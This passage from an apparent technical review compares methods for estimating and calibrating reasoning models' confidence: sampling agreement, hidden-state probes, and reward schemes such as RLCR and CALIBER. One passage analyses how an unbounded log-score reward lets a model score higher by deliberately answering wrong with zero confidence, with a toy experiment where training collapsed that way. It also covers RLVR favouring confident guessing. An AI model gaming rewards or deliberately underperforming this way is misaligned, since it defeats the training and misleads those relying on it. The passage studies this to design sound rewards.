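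This is a good but partial answer to the objection. Tibshirani and colleagues cite proofs that guaranteeing coverage for every individual input, with no assumptions about the data, would require infinitely wide intervals. The adaptive method also needs exchangeability. The calibration data included all eight kinds of subject, and the network would have to extrapolate to a ninth. DS-CP could adjust to a batch of prompts about the new subject, but it would apply the same threshold to all of them.

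A more practical problem, shown in the columns for removed claims, is that both methods discarded about four fifths of all claims to reach a target of only 80%. Rubashevskii and colleagues report that the methods discarded about the same proportion of the true claims. This happens mainly because the scores separate true claims from false ones poorly, which no choice of threshold can fix. If every option on a six-option question received a random score, conformal prediction would still meet a 90% target, but its sets would contain 5.4 options on average. Making the sets smaller requires information about correctness, which has to come from the model through a score such as self-consistency.

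## The case for reading uncertainty from samples and internal states

Many researchers think the model already contains the information needed to separate right answers from wrong ones. When a model can't solve a problem, its answer may change from one attempt to the next, its probabilities may spread more evenly across possible next words where the reasoning goes wrong, and its internal activity may resemble its activity on other problems it failed. An observer can measure all of this without relying on the model's stated confidence, which is just more generated text.

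Most of these methods have no guarantee about correctness. They work on new inputs only if the signal correlates with errors there as it did on earlier inputs, which has to be tested experimentally.

### Agreement between samples

For an answer $a$ to a prompt $x$, Zollo and colleagues define self-consistency as

$$s^*(x,a)=P(A'\equiv a\mid x),$$

where $A'$ is the answer in a fresh, independent response and $\equiv$ means that the two answers match. With $k$ responses, the estimate is the fraction of the other $k-1$ answers that match the first one.

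Matching answers is easy for numbers and harder for free text, because "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" are different strings with the same meaning. Zollo and colleagues use a test from Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in which a small language model judges whether each answer implies the other. The answers match only if the implication holds both ways. "She was born in Lyon" implies "She was born in France", but not the reverse, so they don't match. The check takes at most about 3% of the computation needed to generate one response.

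Semantic entropy, also from Kuhn and colleagues, uses this test to sort the sampled answers into clusters that each have one meaning. In its simplest form, with $p_c$ as the share of samples in cluster $c$, it is

$$\mathrm{SE}(x)=-\sum_c p_c\log p_c.$$

Suppose a model names the capital of Australia ten times. Six answers mean Canberra, three mean Sydney and one means Melbourne. The Canberra answers come in three wordings, each used twice. Clustering the answers by meaning gives a semantic entropy of 0.90 (with natural logarithms). Without clustering, the entropy would be 1.56, and the model would look less certain than it is. Semantic entropy gives one number for the whole question, while self-consistency gives each answer its own score, about 0.6 for Canberra and 0.1 for Melbourne.

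Both measures rely on the assumption that samples with correct answers agree, while those with wrong answers differ from one another. A shift breaks this assumption if the new inputs lead most samples to the same wrong answer. The assumption seems to hold better in some fields than others. With 100 samples per question, Zollo and colleagues found that self-consistency had an ECE of 0.037 on mathematics and 0.144 on factual question answering.

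### Calibration from pairs of responses

Reasoning traces are long, so drawing 100 samples per question is impractical for most users. Zollo and colleagues' method, Binary Agreement for Self-consistency Calibration (BASC), does the extra sampling in advance. It needs as few as two responses to each calibration question and only one to each new question, and it doesn't need to be given the correct answers.

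Call one of the two responses the anchor, and let $B$ be 1 if the other response reaches the same answer and 0 if it doesn't. If the anchor's self-consistency is $S$, the answers match with probability $S$, so

$$\mathbb E[B\mid x,\text{anchor}]=S.$$

A single match is therefore an unbiased observation of self-consistency, although a very noisy one, because it is always 0 or 1. Now let $U$ be any score computed from the anchor alone, such as the average probability of its tokens. Averaging both sides over all questions with the same score gives

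$$\mathbb E[B\mid U]=\mathbb E[S\mid U].$$

Suppose 200 calibration questions have a token probability close to 0.95 and the two answers match on 144 of them. The average self-consistency at that score is then about 0.72, even though its value for any single question is unknown. BASC would give a new response with that score the same confidence.

The full procedure has three steps:

1. Choose a score. It can be the token probability, or the output of a simple classifier that learns to predict agreement from the model's hidden state (its internal numbers) at the last token.
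2. On separate questions, fit a step function from scores to agreement rates that never decreases as the score rises. This is called isotonic regression, and it works by merging neighbouring groups that are out of order. If four equally large groups have agreement rates of 0.4, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.9, the fitted values are 0.4, 0.65, 0.65 and 0.9.
3. For a new question, generate one response, compute its score and look up the fitted value.

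BASC has a guarantee, but only for self-consistency. With $n$ questions in the second step, the calibration error with respect to self-consistency shrinks at least as fast as $n^{-1/6}\sqrt{\log n}$, however poor the score. This rate is slow. Ignoring the logarithm, halving the bound takes 64 times as many questions. For correctness, Zollo and colleagues show that at any reported confidence $C$,

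$$\bigl|\mathbb E[Z\mid C]-C\bigr|\le\bigl|\mathbb E[S\mid C]-C\bigr|+\bigl|\mathbb E[Z-S\mid C]\bigr|.$$

The last term is the gap between how often the model agrees with itself and how often it is right. Adding more unlabelled questions can't reduce it.

BASC was tested on nine open reasoning models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, using 400 calibration questions from each dataset. With a learned score and two responses per question, it lowered the average ECE from 0.197 for raw token probabilities to 0.083. The same procedure with correct answers as labels reached 0.051. The ranking improved less, from an AUROC of 0.655 to 0.685, and even the version with labels reached only 0.732. Self-consistency over 100 samples had reached 0.836, so fresh samples contain information about correctness that these simple classifiers couldn't extract from a single response.

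Zollo and colleagues then calibrated on one kind of data and tested on another. In eight experiments, they changed the language of the mathematics problems, for instance from Romance languages to the other languages. In two, they switched between the mathematics datasets GSM8K and PolyMath, and in six, they switched between three question-answering datasets. The table shows the average ECE.

| Method | New languages | New mathematics dataset | New question-answering dataset |
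|---|---|---|---|
| Raw token probabilities | 0.135 | 0.101 | 0.290 |
| BASC on token probabilities | 0.081 | 0.140 | 0.180 |
| BASC with a learned score | 0.076 | 0.095 | 0.157 |
| Self-consistency, 100 samples | 0.045 | 0.035 | 0.141 |

When transferred between the mathematics datasets, BASC on token probabilities did worse than no correction, and its Brier score rose from 0.127 to 0.153. Without shift, this variant had the lowest ECE of the methods that use no labels. Zollo and colleagues suggest that the relationship between token probability and agreement varies by dataset, so a probability of 0.95 might go with 72% agreement on one and 90% on another. The learned score avoided this problem but barely improved on raw probabilities in these transfers, and two transfers are limited evidence.

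Sampling 100 times is less exposed to this problem because it measures agreement on each new question instead of relying on a scale set on earlier data. Its error on question answering is about the same with shift as without it. The remaining error is mainly the difference between how often the samples agree and how often they are correct.

### What a second response adds

A user who can generate two responses to each new question has better options. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, ran three open reasoning models (gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-R1-8B) on 17 tasks in mathematics, other technical subjects and the humanities. They collected ten responses per question and repeatedly drew smaller sets to see how much each extra response helps. They compared self-consistency (here, the share of responses that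 give the majority answer), the confidence the models stated alongside that answer, and the plain average of the two. The table shows AUROC.

| Signal | Responses | Mathematics | Other technical subjects | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Stated confidence | 8 | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Self-consistency | 2 | 0.706 | 0.666 | 0.633 |
| Self-consistency | 8 | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
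| Average of both | 2 | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |
| Average of both | 8 | 0.884 | 0.820 | 0.770 |

In all three fields, combining self-consistency with stated confidence over two responses worked better than using either signal alone over eight. One reason is that self-consistency over two responses can only be 1 or 0.5, which leaves many questions tied, and stated confidence can break the ties. The weights on the two signals hardly matter as long as both count. This is evidence against ignoring what the model says about its own confidence, since the best method that uses few responses partly relies on it.

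Zollo and colleagues found stated confidence much weaker, with an AUROC of 0.635. But they asked for it in a separate response after the answer, used different models and tasks, and compared it with 100 samples instead of eight. Self-consistency was still improving at eight samples in Del and colleagues' data, so the number of samples may explain the different results. Del and colleagues also found that, with gpt-oss-20b, self-consistency was weaker under long reasoning than under short reasoning for the same number of tokens. Long reasoning may already rule out the alternatives that would otherwise appear as disagreement between samples.

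The results were strongest in mathematics, which Del and colleagues connect with RLVR's focus on that field, though they did not test this explanation. Much of the lead comes from one of the three mathematics tasks, a set of only 60 competition problems. Going from one stated confidence to two responses with both signals raised AUROC by 0.231 on that set and by 0.129 in mathematics overall. Without the set, the gain in mathematics is 0.079, against 0.064 in each of the other fields, and the lead over other technical subjects at two responses shrinks from 0.040 to 0.014. AUROC was slightly higher on engineering questions (0.865) than on mathematics questions from the same collection of exams (0.855), and it was lowest on law (0.654). These results suggest that agreement is a weaker guide in some subjects than in others, but they do not test a change between calibration and use.

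### Uncertainty along the trace

Sampling compares only the final answers. A single trace also contains thousands of small choices between words, and the probabilities behind them are available at no extra cost to anyone running the model. The usual measure at position $t$ is the entropy of the next-token distribution,

$$H_t=-\sum_{v}p(v\mid v_{<t})\log p(v\mid v_{<t}),$$

which is near zero when one token is almost certain and larger when many are plausible.

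Most earlier methods averaged such values over the whole trace. Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, tracked how the values changed along it. Besides entropy, they used $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the chosen token, which is highest when $p$ is 0.5, and a measure of how strongly a small change in the model's parameters would change the probability. They calculated all three for the next token and again for the eventual answer, which gave six curves per trace. They reduced each curve to its average in the early, middle and late parts of the trace, its slope, and how closely it follows a straight line. A logistic regression on the resulting 30 numbers predicted whether the answer was right.

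| Model | AUROC on GSM8K (school mathematics) | AUROC on ProntoQA (logic puzzles) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 0.783 | 0.799 |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 0.758 | 0.550 |
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5B | 0.807 | 0.519 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill, 1.5B | 0.786 | 0.672 |
| Qwen 3, 0.6B | 0.727 | 0.657 |

The highest result, 0.807, comes from a model whose profile was almost useless on the logic puzzles. On GSM8K, the first 300 tokens alone gave an AUROC of up to 0.801, so a system could abandon a failing trace early.

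In one example, Qwen 3 was asked how much more likely one odd die roll was than two in a row. In both a successful and an unsuccessful trace on variants of this question, it correctly calculated the probabilities as 50% and 25% and considered both their difference and their ratio. The unsuccessful trace chose the ratio and answered 200% instead of 25%. At that point, the uncertainty signal rose to about 2.4 times its average over the surrounding 200 tokens.

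This signal can remain reliable under a shift only if uncertainty rises for the same reasons on new inputs as on old ones. But the largest peaks in both die traces came at the opening and at the heading of the final answer, where nothing had gone wrong. ProntoQA uses deliberately improbable words, which may raise entropy whether or not the logic is sound. The shape of the curves also depended on the model, with correct traces following a straighter line than incorrect ones in Llama 3.1 and a less straight line in the reasoning models. The paper is inconsistent about slope, since its abstract associates a steeper decline with correct traces and its discussion associates it with incorrect ones.

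The parameter-based measure was higher than normal for the steps of incorrect traces but lower for their final answers, which complicates the usual idea that errors come with unfamiliarity. Grünefeld and colleagues interpret this to mean that the model takes poorly supported steps towards a wrong answer that resembles the training data. If so, looking only at the end of the trace is risky, especially since the answer's probability tends to rise there anyway.

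The narrow range of tasks leaves most of the question about shift open. Grünefeld and colleagues trained and tested each classifier on a single dataset. Both datasets consist of short problems with checkable answers, and the largest model had 8 billion parameters. They also limited traces to 2,048 tokens before forcing an answer, then discarded responses that still had none, which removed about 10% of the reasoning models' samples. Factual questions, open-ended writing and the much longer traces of current models remain untested.

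### Probes on hidden states

As it processes each token, a language model computes a long list of numbers, its hidden state $h$. A probe is a small classifier that learns from labelled examples to predict correctness from these numbers. The simplest kind is linear:

$$\hat P(Z=1\mid h)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}.$$

The vector $w$ is a direction in the space of hidden states, and the probe's confidence rises as the state moves along it. A probe needs only one response to estimate confidence, and Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *From Signals to Transfer* that training on 128 to 256 labelled examples is enough for most of the benefit.

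A probe works on a new dataset only if right and wrong answers there differ along a direction similar to the one it learned. Suppose that hidden states vary equally in all directions and that the ideal probe for a new task has an AUROC of 0.85. A probe with a cosine similarity of 0.5 to the ideal one would have an AUROC of about 0.70, and one with a similarity of 0 would do no better than chance. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that most pairs of probes for different tasks had a cosine similarity below 0.5, and that transfer succeeded only between probes with similar directions.

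Srey and colleagues compared 19 kinds of input for probes across seven datasets. Raw hidden states and attention patterns (which record how strongly the model draws on each earlier token) were hard to beat when training and test questions came from the same dataset. Performance clearly dropped on a new dataset, and it dropped more when the format also changed, for instance from short answers to multiple choice. The raw inputs lost much of their lead. Compressed summaries, such as the ten highest token probabilities, kept more of their performance, and more complex classifiers generally transferred worse than linear ones. The extra detail in raw inputs apparently helps a probe learn peculiarities of its training data.

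They then trained probes on all seven datasets and used them to rate individual claims in longer texts about books, cities, films and other subjects. On average, these probes did roughly as well as methods that need no training, including semantic entropy with five samples. But the ranking of the methods varied by model and subject, and some combinations performed close to chance.

Other studies are more encouraging. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) applied a probe trained on GSM8K to the competition problems in OlympiadBench without retraining, and its accuracy on the answers it kept was close to that of a probe trained on OlympiadBench. Transfer in the other direction was slightly worse but still beat all the baselines. *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) trained probes on trivia questions, using the hidden state after the question and before the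 first word of the answer. These probes predicted success on several other knowledge datasets better than the models' stated confidence did. In a test on MMLU with Llama 3.1 8B, *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that probes trained on simple factual statements generally did better than probes trained on MMLU itself.

These successes mostly involve transfer within one broad kind of task, such as between mathematics tasks or between knowledge tasks. That fits the idea that only related tasks share a direction, although Srey and colleagues saw performance drop even between datasets with the same format. Some researchers also update a probe while the model is writing its trace, a form of test-time training.

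It is also unclear how much the hidden states add to what the text already shows. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on traces from two Qwen3 models working on hard mathematics problems. On new problems from the same collections, the probe had an AUROC of 0.81 for both models. A classifier that used only eleven features of the text, such as how often the trace backtracks and where the final answer appears, reached 0.78 for the smaller model and 0.77 for the larger. The difference was real but below the 0.05 that the researchers had set beforehand as the minimum for concluding that a probe used information from the hidden states.

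BASC supports the same conclusion. When Zollo and colleagues replaced the model's own hidden state with an outside model's embedding of the question and response, the AUROC fell from 0.708 to 0.705. This helps anyone who uses a model through a provider's service and can't see its internals, but it weakens the claim that the internals hold much information about errors that the text lacks.

### When every sample makes the same mistake

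The main objection to sampling is that the samples can share an error. Suppose a parliament has raised a tax threshold since the model's training. If every sample gives the old figure, self-consistency is 1 and semantic entropy is 0. BASC learned its confidence from agreement, so its confidence is likely to be high too. Drawing more samples only makes the estimate of agreement more precise. Zollo and colleagues acknowledge that their method may fail in the same way wherever a model is consistently wrong.

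Supporters of sampling can reply that disagreement between samples still ranks answers usefully, even where agreement is a poor estimate of accuracy. For the Qwen3 models in Zollo and colleagues' study, the AUROC of self-consistency ranged from 0.718 to 0.903 over the five datasets. The lowest value, on WebQuestions, where calibration was also worst, is still well above the 0.5 expected by chance. A system that abstains when samples disagree would avoid many errors on that dataset.

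The reply is limited, however, because samples can all agree on a wrong answer. Suppose that 60% of a model's answers are unanimous and right, 6% are unanimous and wrong, and the samples disagree on the rest. If the system answers only when every sample agrees, 6 of every 66 answers it gives are wrong, and no threshold on agreement can lower this 9% error rate. If a shift doubles the share of unanimous errors and leaves the share of unanimous right answers unchanged, the rate rises to 17% without any visible sign.

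A probe trained on correct answers could in principle catch these errors, because it doesn't depend on disagreement. Subhnil and colleagues' results give little support for this. They continued each failed trace many times from different points, including from the bare problem. For the larger model, the probe's confidence was at least 0.5 in 47% of the failures where another attempt would have succeeded. The figure was 81% where a single step had made the trace unrecoverable, and about the same for problems that the model could hardly ever solve from the start. The wrong answers to these hard problems need not agree with one another, but the probe did worst where retrying would help least. A probe trained differently on the same hidden states was confident more often in the first kind of failure than in the second, so the pattern may reflect the probe's training as much as the model.

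It therefore matters a lot how often current models make scattered rather than shared mistakes. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently across repeated runs and variants, their average fell to 85.8%, with scores from 80.5% to 92.4%. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, names OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as the top scorer.

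If these models had failed on the same families every time, the stricter score would have matched the single-try score. All five also scored 100% on the lenient version, which requires only one success in four attempts. Their errors therefore varied between attempts, and repeated sampling, or asking the question in slightly different ways, would have exposed many of them. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers across the exam, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text.

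This is the most favorable case for sampling, because the models could do the tasks but did them unreliably. Kelly and colleagues also chose original questions that at least one of five models had failed at least once in four runs, so the error rates don't describe easy questions in general. Since the best models solved every family at least once, the exam can't show how often they would all agree on a wrong answer, such as an outdated tax threshold.

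## The case for training models to state their confidence

Self-consistency and probes measure a model's uncertainty from outside. The alternative is to train the model to end each response with the probability that its answer is right, which researchers call verbalized confidence. Stating this probability adds a few tokens, anyone who can read the output can use it, and the model can draw on the question and its whole reasoning trace when it writes the number.

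Supporters of this approach see stating confidence accurately as a skill that models can learn. Without such training, reasoning models mostly state high confidence whether or not they are right. A model rewarded for accurate confidence on thousands of problems could learn to recognize signs that its answer may be wrong, such as a step it couldn't check or a name it only partly recalls. If those signs are similar across subjects, the skill should carry over to subjects that the training didn't cover.

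Training models to state their confidence predates reasoning models. In *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) fine-tuned GPT-3 to state its confidence in its answers to arithmetic questions. The model stayed moderately calibrated on types of question it had not been trained on. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) trained models to predict from a question alone whether they would answer it correctly. The predictions partly generalized to new tasks but were less well calibrated there.

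### Why a reward for correctness encourages confident guessing

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. If a model has a 5% chance of guessing an obscure date correctly, guessing earns 0.05 on average and admitting ignorance earns 0. Training therefore favours guessing, which may also make the model less likely to abstain. The reward is the same whether the model states its guess with high or low confidence.

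In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, on 20,000 questions adapted from HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two paragraphs. RLVR raised accuracy from 39.7% to 63.0%, but the model's ECE was 0.37, equal to its error rate, as happens when a model claims near-certainty every time. Its AUROC was 0.50, no better than chance.

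### A reward for honest confidence

Their remedy, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), subtracts a penalty for inaccurate confidence. With $Z$ as correctness (1 or 0) and $C$ as the stated confidence, the reward is

$$R=Z-(C-Z)^2.$$

Suppose an answer has probability $p$ of being right and the model states $c$. The average penalty is

$$p(1-c)^2+(1-p)c^2=(c-p)^2+p(1-p),$$

and subtracting it from the average correctness $p$ gives

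$$\mathbb E[R]=p^2-(c-p)^2.$$

The second term is zero only when $c=p$, so whatever answer the model gives, it earns the highest expected reward by stating its confidence honestly. The expected reward is then $p^2$, which increases with $p$, so the model also does best to give the answer most likely to be right.

Suppose the model can choose among three answers, which have a 60%, 30% and 0% chance of being right. The last column of the table replaces the squared error with another common penalty, the log score, which is $-\ln c$ for a right answer and $-\ln(1-c)$ for a wrong one.

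| Answer | Chance of being right | Stated confidence | Expected reward, squared error | Expected reward, log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best answer, honest | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.36 | −0.07 |
| Best answer, claimed as certain | 0.6 | 1 | 0.20 | −∞ |
| Weaker answer, honest | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.09 | −0.31 |
| Deliberately wrong answer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under the log score, a model can get a higher total reward by deliberately answering wrong than by trying. It receives no penalty because it predicts its own failure with certainty. An honest attempt with a 60% chance of success receives an average reward of 0.60 for correctness, but an average log penalty of 0.67. Trying gives a higher expected reward only if the chance of success is above about 65%.

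The problem arises because the log penalty has no upper limit. Raising the reward for a right answer from 1 to 5 would confine the problem to questions with less than about a 2% chance of success, but no finite reward removes it. Damani and colleagues prove that bounded penalties avoid the problem if they favour honest probabilities and the reward for correctness is large enough. Squared error meets both conditions.

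Training with the log score failed in a toy task where a model observes up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and predicts the next. The model gave an invalid answer with confidence 0 almost every time, so its accuracy and ECE were both 0. With the squared error, it was right 34.4% of the time and had an ECE of 0.02. On HotpotQA, though, the model trained with the log score didn't collapse and did only slightly worse than the one trained with the squared error.

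A weakness of the squared error is that the model gains less by improving on questions it rarely solves, because its expected reward under RLCR is $p^2$. Raising the chance of success on a hard question from 5% to 10% adds 0.05 to the expected reward under RLVR but only 0.0075 under RLCR. This did little harm on HotpotQA, where accuracy was 62.1% with RLCR and 63.0% with RLVR.

### What carried over to new datasets

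Damani and colleagues then tested the models on six other datasets without further training. They also tested a classifier, a second 7-billion-parameter model that takes the RLVR model's responses and predicts whether they are right.

| Method | HotpotQA, ECE | HotpotQA, AUROC | Six others, accuracy | Six others, ECE | Six others, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
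| RLVR | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLVR with separate classifier | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLCR did best on the new datasets by every measure in the table, but its ECE rose sevenfold, from 0.03 to 0.21, so its stated confidence matched its accuracy much less closely. Its AUROC hardly changed, which means it was still about as good at ranking its answers within a dataset. Whether this counts as generalization depends on what the confidence is used for.

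A trivial baseline is a system that always states a confidence of 0.62, RLCR's accuracy on HotpotQA. Its expected calibration error (ECE) on a new dataset would be the absolute difference between 0.62 and its accuracy there.

| Dataset | RLCR accuracy | RLCR ECE | ECE of a constant 0.62 | RLCR AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 12.1% | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| TriviaQA | 60.8% | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.73 |
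| CommonsenseQA | 91.3% | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.73 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 41.5% | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.55 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 45.4% | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.72 |
| GSM8K | 86.3% | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.74 |
| Average | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.68 |

On average, the constant would have been only slightly worse calibrated than RLCR. Given RLCR's accuracy, its calibration error must come mostly from overconfidence on SimpleQA (12% accuracy, ECE 0.34) and mostly from underconfidence on CommonsenseQA (91% accuracy, ECE 0.30). The model's stated confidence seems to have stayed too close to its success rate on HotpotQA when questions were much harder or easier.

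Unlike the constant, RLCR's confidence still ranks answers usefully on most of these datasets, though hardly on GPQA. Where it does, a user can pick out the least certain quarter of the answers for a person to check. To act only on answers that are 95% likely to be right, the user would first need labelled examples from the new task to correct the confidence scale.

The reward contributed more to these results than the analysis of possible errors that the model writes before stating its confidence. Without that analysis, RLCR's average ECE on the new datasets rose from 0.21 to 0.26. Asking the RLVR model to write such an analysis lowered its ECE only from 0.46 to 0.39.

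The choice of training data also mattered. When Damani and colleagues trained on mathematics instead, RLCR's average ECE on five other datasets was 0.25 and its average AUROC was 0.60. A variant that first imitated uncertainty analyses written by DeepSeek-R1 had a better ECE (0.18) and AUROC (0.66) on those datasets, but its accuracy was 43.8%, compared with 50.9% for plain RLCR. The variant often reached the right answer in its trace but then put an unrelated number in the answer field, apparently a habit from the mathematics training. Adding one line to the prompt raised its accuracy to 49.8%.

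RLCR transferred much less well when another team tested it. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning*, used it to train a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on mathematics. The ECE averaged 0.189 on mathematics, then rose to 0.218 on programming, 0.404 on logic questions and 0.562 on a subset of GPQA, entirely because of overconfidence. The team's own method, which rewards a wider gap in confidence between promising and unpromising points in a trace, had an ECE of 0.102 on the same GPQA questions. However, it measures confidence with a probe, and a probe on a model trained only for correctness reached 0.110, so most of the advantage over RLCR may come from the probe.

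### Confidence before and after reasoning

A model that is overconfident on hard datasets and underconfident on easy ones may lack a good estimate of how hard a question is. Finlay and colleagues train for that estimate separately. In their method, CALIBER, the model states one confidence before it reasons and another after it answers.

During training, the model attempts each question 32 times. If 20 attempts succeed, the target for the confidence it states before reasoning is $20/32=0.625$ on every attempt. The target for the confidence it states after answering is 1 on the 20 successful attempts and 0 on the other 12. Training penalizes the squared difference between each stated confidence and its target, and still rewards correct answers.

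The confidence stated before reasoning was hard to train alongside the rest. Like most methods of this kind, CALIBER uses a version of group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which learns only from differences in reward between attempts at the same question. If the model writes 0.8 before all 32 attempts, they all receive the same penalty, so nothing pushes the number up or down. Finlay and colleagues therefore first train this number alone, for 400 of the 500 steps with a 7-billion-parameter model and for 100 steps with a 30-billion-parameter one.

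CALIBER trained two models on mathematics, where their final confidence had an ECE of 0.028 for the smaller model and 0.022 for the larger. The table compares CALIBER with the paper's own implementation of RLCR on other subjects.

| Model and dataset | CALIBER accuracy | ECE, RLVR | ECE, RLCR | ECE, CALIBER | AUROC, RLCR | AUROC, CALIBER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, GPQA | 38% | 0.609 | 0.149 | 0.093 | 0.601 | 0.585 |
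| 7B, TriviaQA | 63% | 0.317 | 0.161 | 0.082 | 0.814 | 0.809 |
| 7B, SimpleQA | 5% | 0.789 | 0.546 | 0.296 | 0.655 | 0.669 |
| 30B, GPQA | 58% | 0.400 | 0.130 | 0.025 | 0.618 | 0.731 |
| 30B, TriviaQA | 57% | 0.418 | 0.144 | 0.111 | 0.808 | 0.857 |
| 30B, SimpleQA | 5% | 0.942 | 0.437 | 0.399 | 0.670 | 0.673 |

CALIBER was better calibrated than RLCR in all six cases, and the larger model remained almost as well calibrated on GPQA. On SimpleQA, however, it answered one question in twenty correctly but stated an average confidence of about 0.45.

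Finlay and colleagues swapped the targets to test whether the match between number and target matters. On mathematics, the swapped version of the smaller model was as well calibrated as CALIBER. On the other subjects, swapping raised the ECE for both models. For the smaller model, it rose from 0.296 to 0.529 on SimpleQA. The comparison is less reliable for the larger model, because the swapped version apparently trained for 400 steps in its first stage instead of 100.

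The two numbers also show how reasoning changes a model's confidence.

| Model and dataset | Right answers, before | Right answers, after | Wrong answers, before | Wrong answers, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, GPQA | 0.528 | 0.466 | 0.510 | 0.408 |
| 7B, TriviaQA | 0.641 | 0.813 | 0.514 | 0.540 |
| 7B, SimpleQA | 0.429 | 0.468 | 0.372 | 0.339 |
| 30B, GPQA | 0.890 | 0.648 | 0.888 | 0.504 |
| 30B, TriviaQA | 0.899 | 0.797 | 0.885 | 0.525 |
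| 30B, SimpleQA | 0.878 | 0.534 | 0.876 | 0.443 |

On average across the three datasets, the smaller model's confidence rose by 5.0 points when the model was right and fell by 3.6 points when it was wrong. The larger model's confidence fell in both cases, but it fell more when the model was wrong.

A trace can contain evidence that the answer is wrong, as one of the smaller model's mathematics errors shows. The problem was to find how many people each flu patient infects per round if 196 people are infected after two rounds. The model set up the wrong equation and got about 13.5. Because the answer had to be a whole number, it guessed 14, and its confidence dropped from 0.8 to 0.3.

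Finlay and colleagues suggest that CALIBER transfers well because the model learns to judge how solvable a question is before it commits to an approach. The larger model's results are evidence against this. Before reasoning, it stated a confidence of about 0.88 on SimpleQA, where it almost always fails, and about the same on GPQA and TriviaQA. This first estimate hardly changed with the subject, and nearly all of the correction came after reasoning. The explanation fits the smaller model better, since its confidence before reasoning fell from about 0.75 on mathematics to under 0.4 on SimpleQA.

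### Why the stated numbers bunch together

Most models use only a few of the confidence values between 0 and 1. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled ten responses per question from three open models. Fewer than 5% of the responses stated a confidence below 0.5, and wrong answers also came with high confidence. This starting distribution, which they call the confidence prior, carries over into reinforcement learning because the model learns only from the numbers it happens to write.

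Suppose the model writes the value $c_i$ with probability $\pi_i$. Let $u_i$ be the expected reward for that value and $J$ the average reward over all values. The gradient on the logit $\eta_i$, the raw score that determines $\pi_i$, is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \eta_i}=\pi_i\,(u_i-J).$$

Training therefore pushes the model only weakly towards a confidence value it rarely states, however good that value is. Suppose the model solves a kind of problem 30% of the time, but states a confidence of 0.9 in 99% of its responses and 0.3 in the rest. The expected reward for stating 0.3 is higher by 0.36, but the push towards it is only $0.01\times0.99\times0.36\approx0.0036$. If the model stated each value half of the time, the push would be 0.09, about 25 times as strong.

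When Wang, Luo and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, its expected calibration error (ECE) fell but its AUROC did not rise. This was because the model shifted its confidence between a few common values, which corrected the average without separating right answers from wrong ones. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard mathematics set than on an easier one, but its mean confidence was only 9.7% lower.

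The proposed fix, CalibSFT, is a round of supervised fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning. The original model writes 50 responses to each question. Each response gets a confidence target, which is the average of the model's success rate on that question and the response's own correctness (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If 30 of the 50 are right, the right ones get 0.8 and the wrong ones 0.3. CalibSFT then selects equal numbers of examples for every target value, so that the model trains on the whole range of confidence levels. The model learns to imitate the confidence in all of these examples, but the reasoning only in those with right answers. This way, it can learn to assign lower confidence to wrong answers without learning to produce more of them.

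Wang, Luo and colleagues tried CalibSFT with five reinforcement learning methods, training on mathematics and testing on eight datasets from other fields. On those datasets, CalibSFT lowered RLCR's average ECE from 0.312 to 0.182 and raised its AUROC from 0.694 to 0.713. Across the five methods, ECE ranged from 0.240 to 0.480 without CalibSFT and from 0.173 to 0.189 with it. The narrow range with CalibSFT suggests that the starting distribution mattered more than the details of each method's reward.

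Fine-tuning with CalibSFT was not enough without reinforcement learning. It lowered the ECE on the eight datasets from 0.469 to 0.255, but also lowered the AUROC from 0.657 to 0.612. Even when CalibSFT was combined with RLCR, the ECE was about twice as high in other fields as in mathematics, where it was 0.086.

### Reading the number instead of sampling it

*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) objects to sampling the confidence as text because sampling adds noise. A model that writes 0.6 half the time and 1.0 the other half has an average confidence of 0.8, but its expected squared error is 0.04 higher than if it always wrote 0.8.

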